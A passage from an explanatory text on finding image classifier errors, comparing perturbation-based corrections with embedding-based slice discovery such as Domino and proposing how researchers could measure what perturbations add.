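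This advantage depends on corrections reflecting the causes of errors. Often they don't, as with the missing buildings in Abid and colleagues' elephant experiment. With ordinary pixel perturbations, the developer might see only noise for both dogs.

Combining the methods may make more sense than choosing between them. A developer could use Domino to find a group such as white dogs in snow, then compute corrections within that group to get ideas about the cause. The viaduct example worked roughly like this. Any explanation would still have to pass the same tests on new images as a pattern found any other way.

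To measure what perturbations add, researchers would have to group the same errors by perturbation and by embedding, then compare the results. Neither Domino's original tests nor the comparisons in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* and *GH-ESD* include a method that groups perturbations. Unless another study has made that comparison, the added value of perturbations has been argued for but not measured.

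The 886 public settings would suit this comparison well because they come with trained classifiers and known groups. Those groups also contain correctly classified images, which have no correcting perturbation, so researchers could score both methods on the errors alone, using the same number of groups for each.
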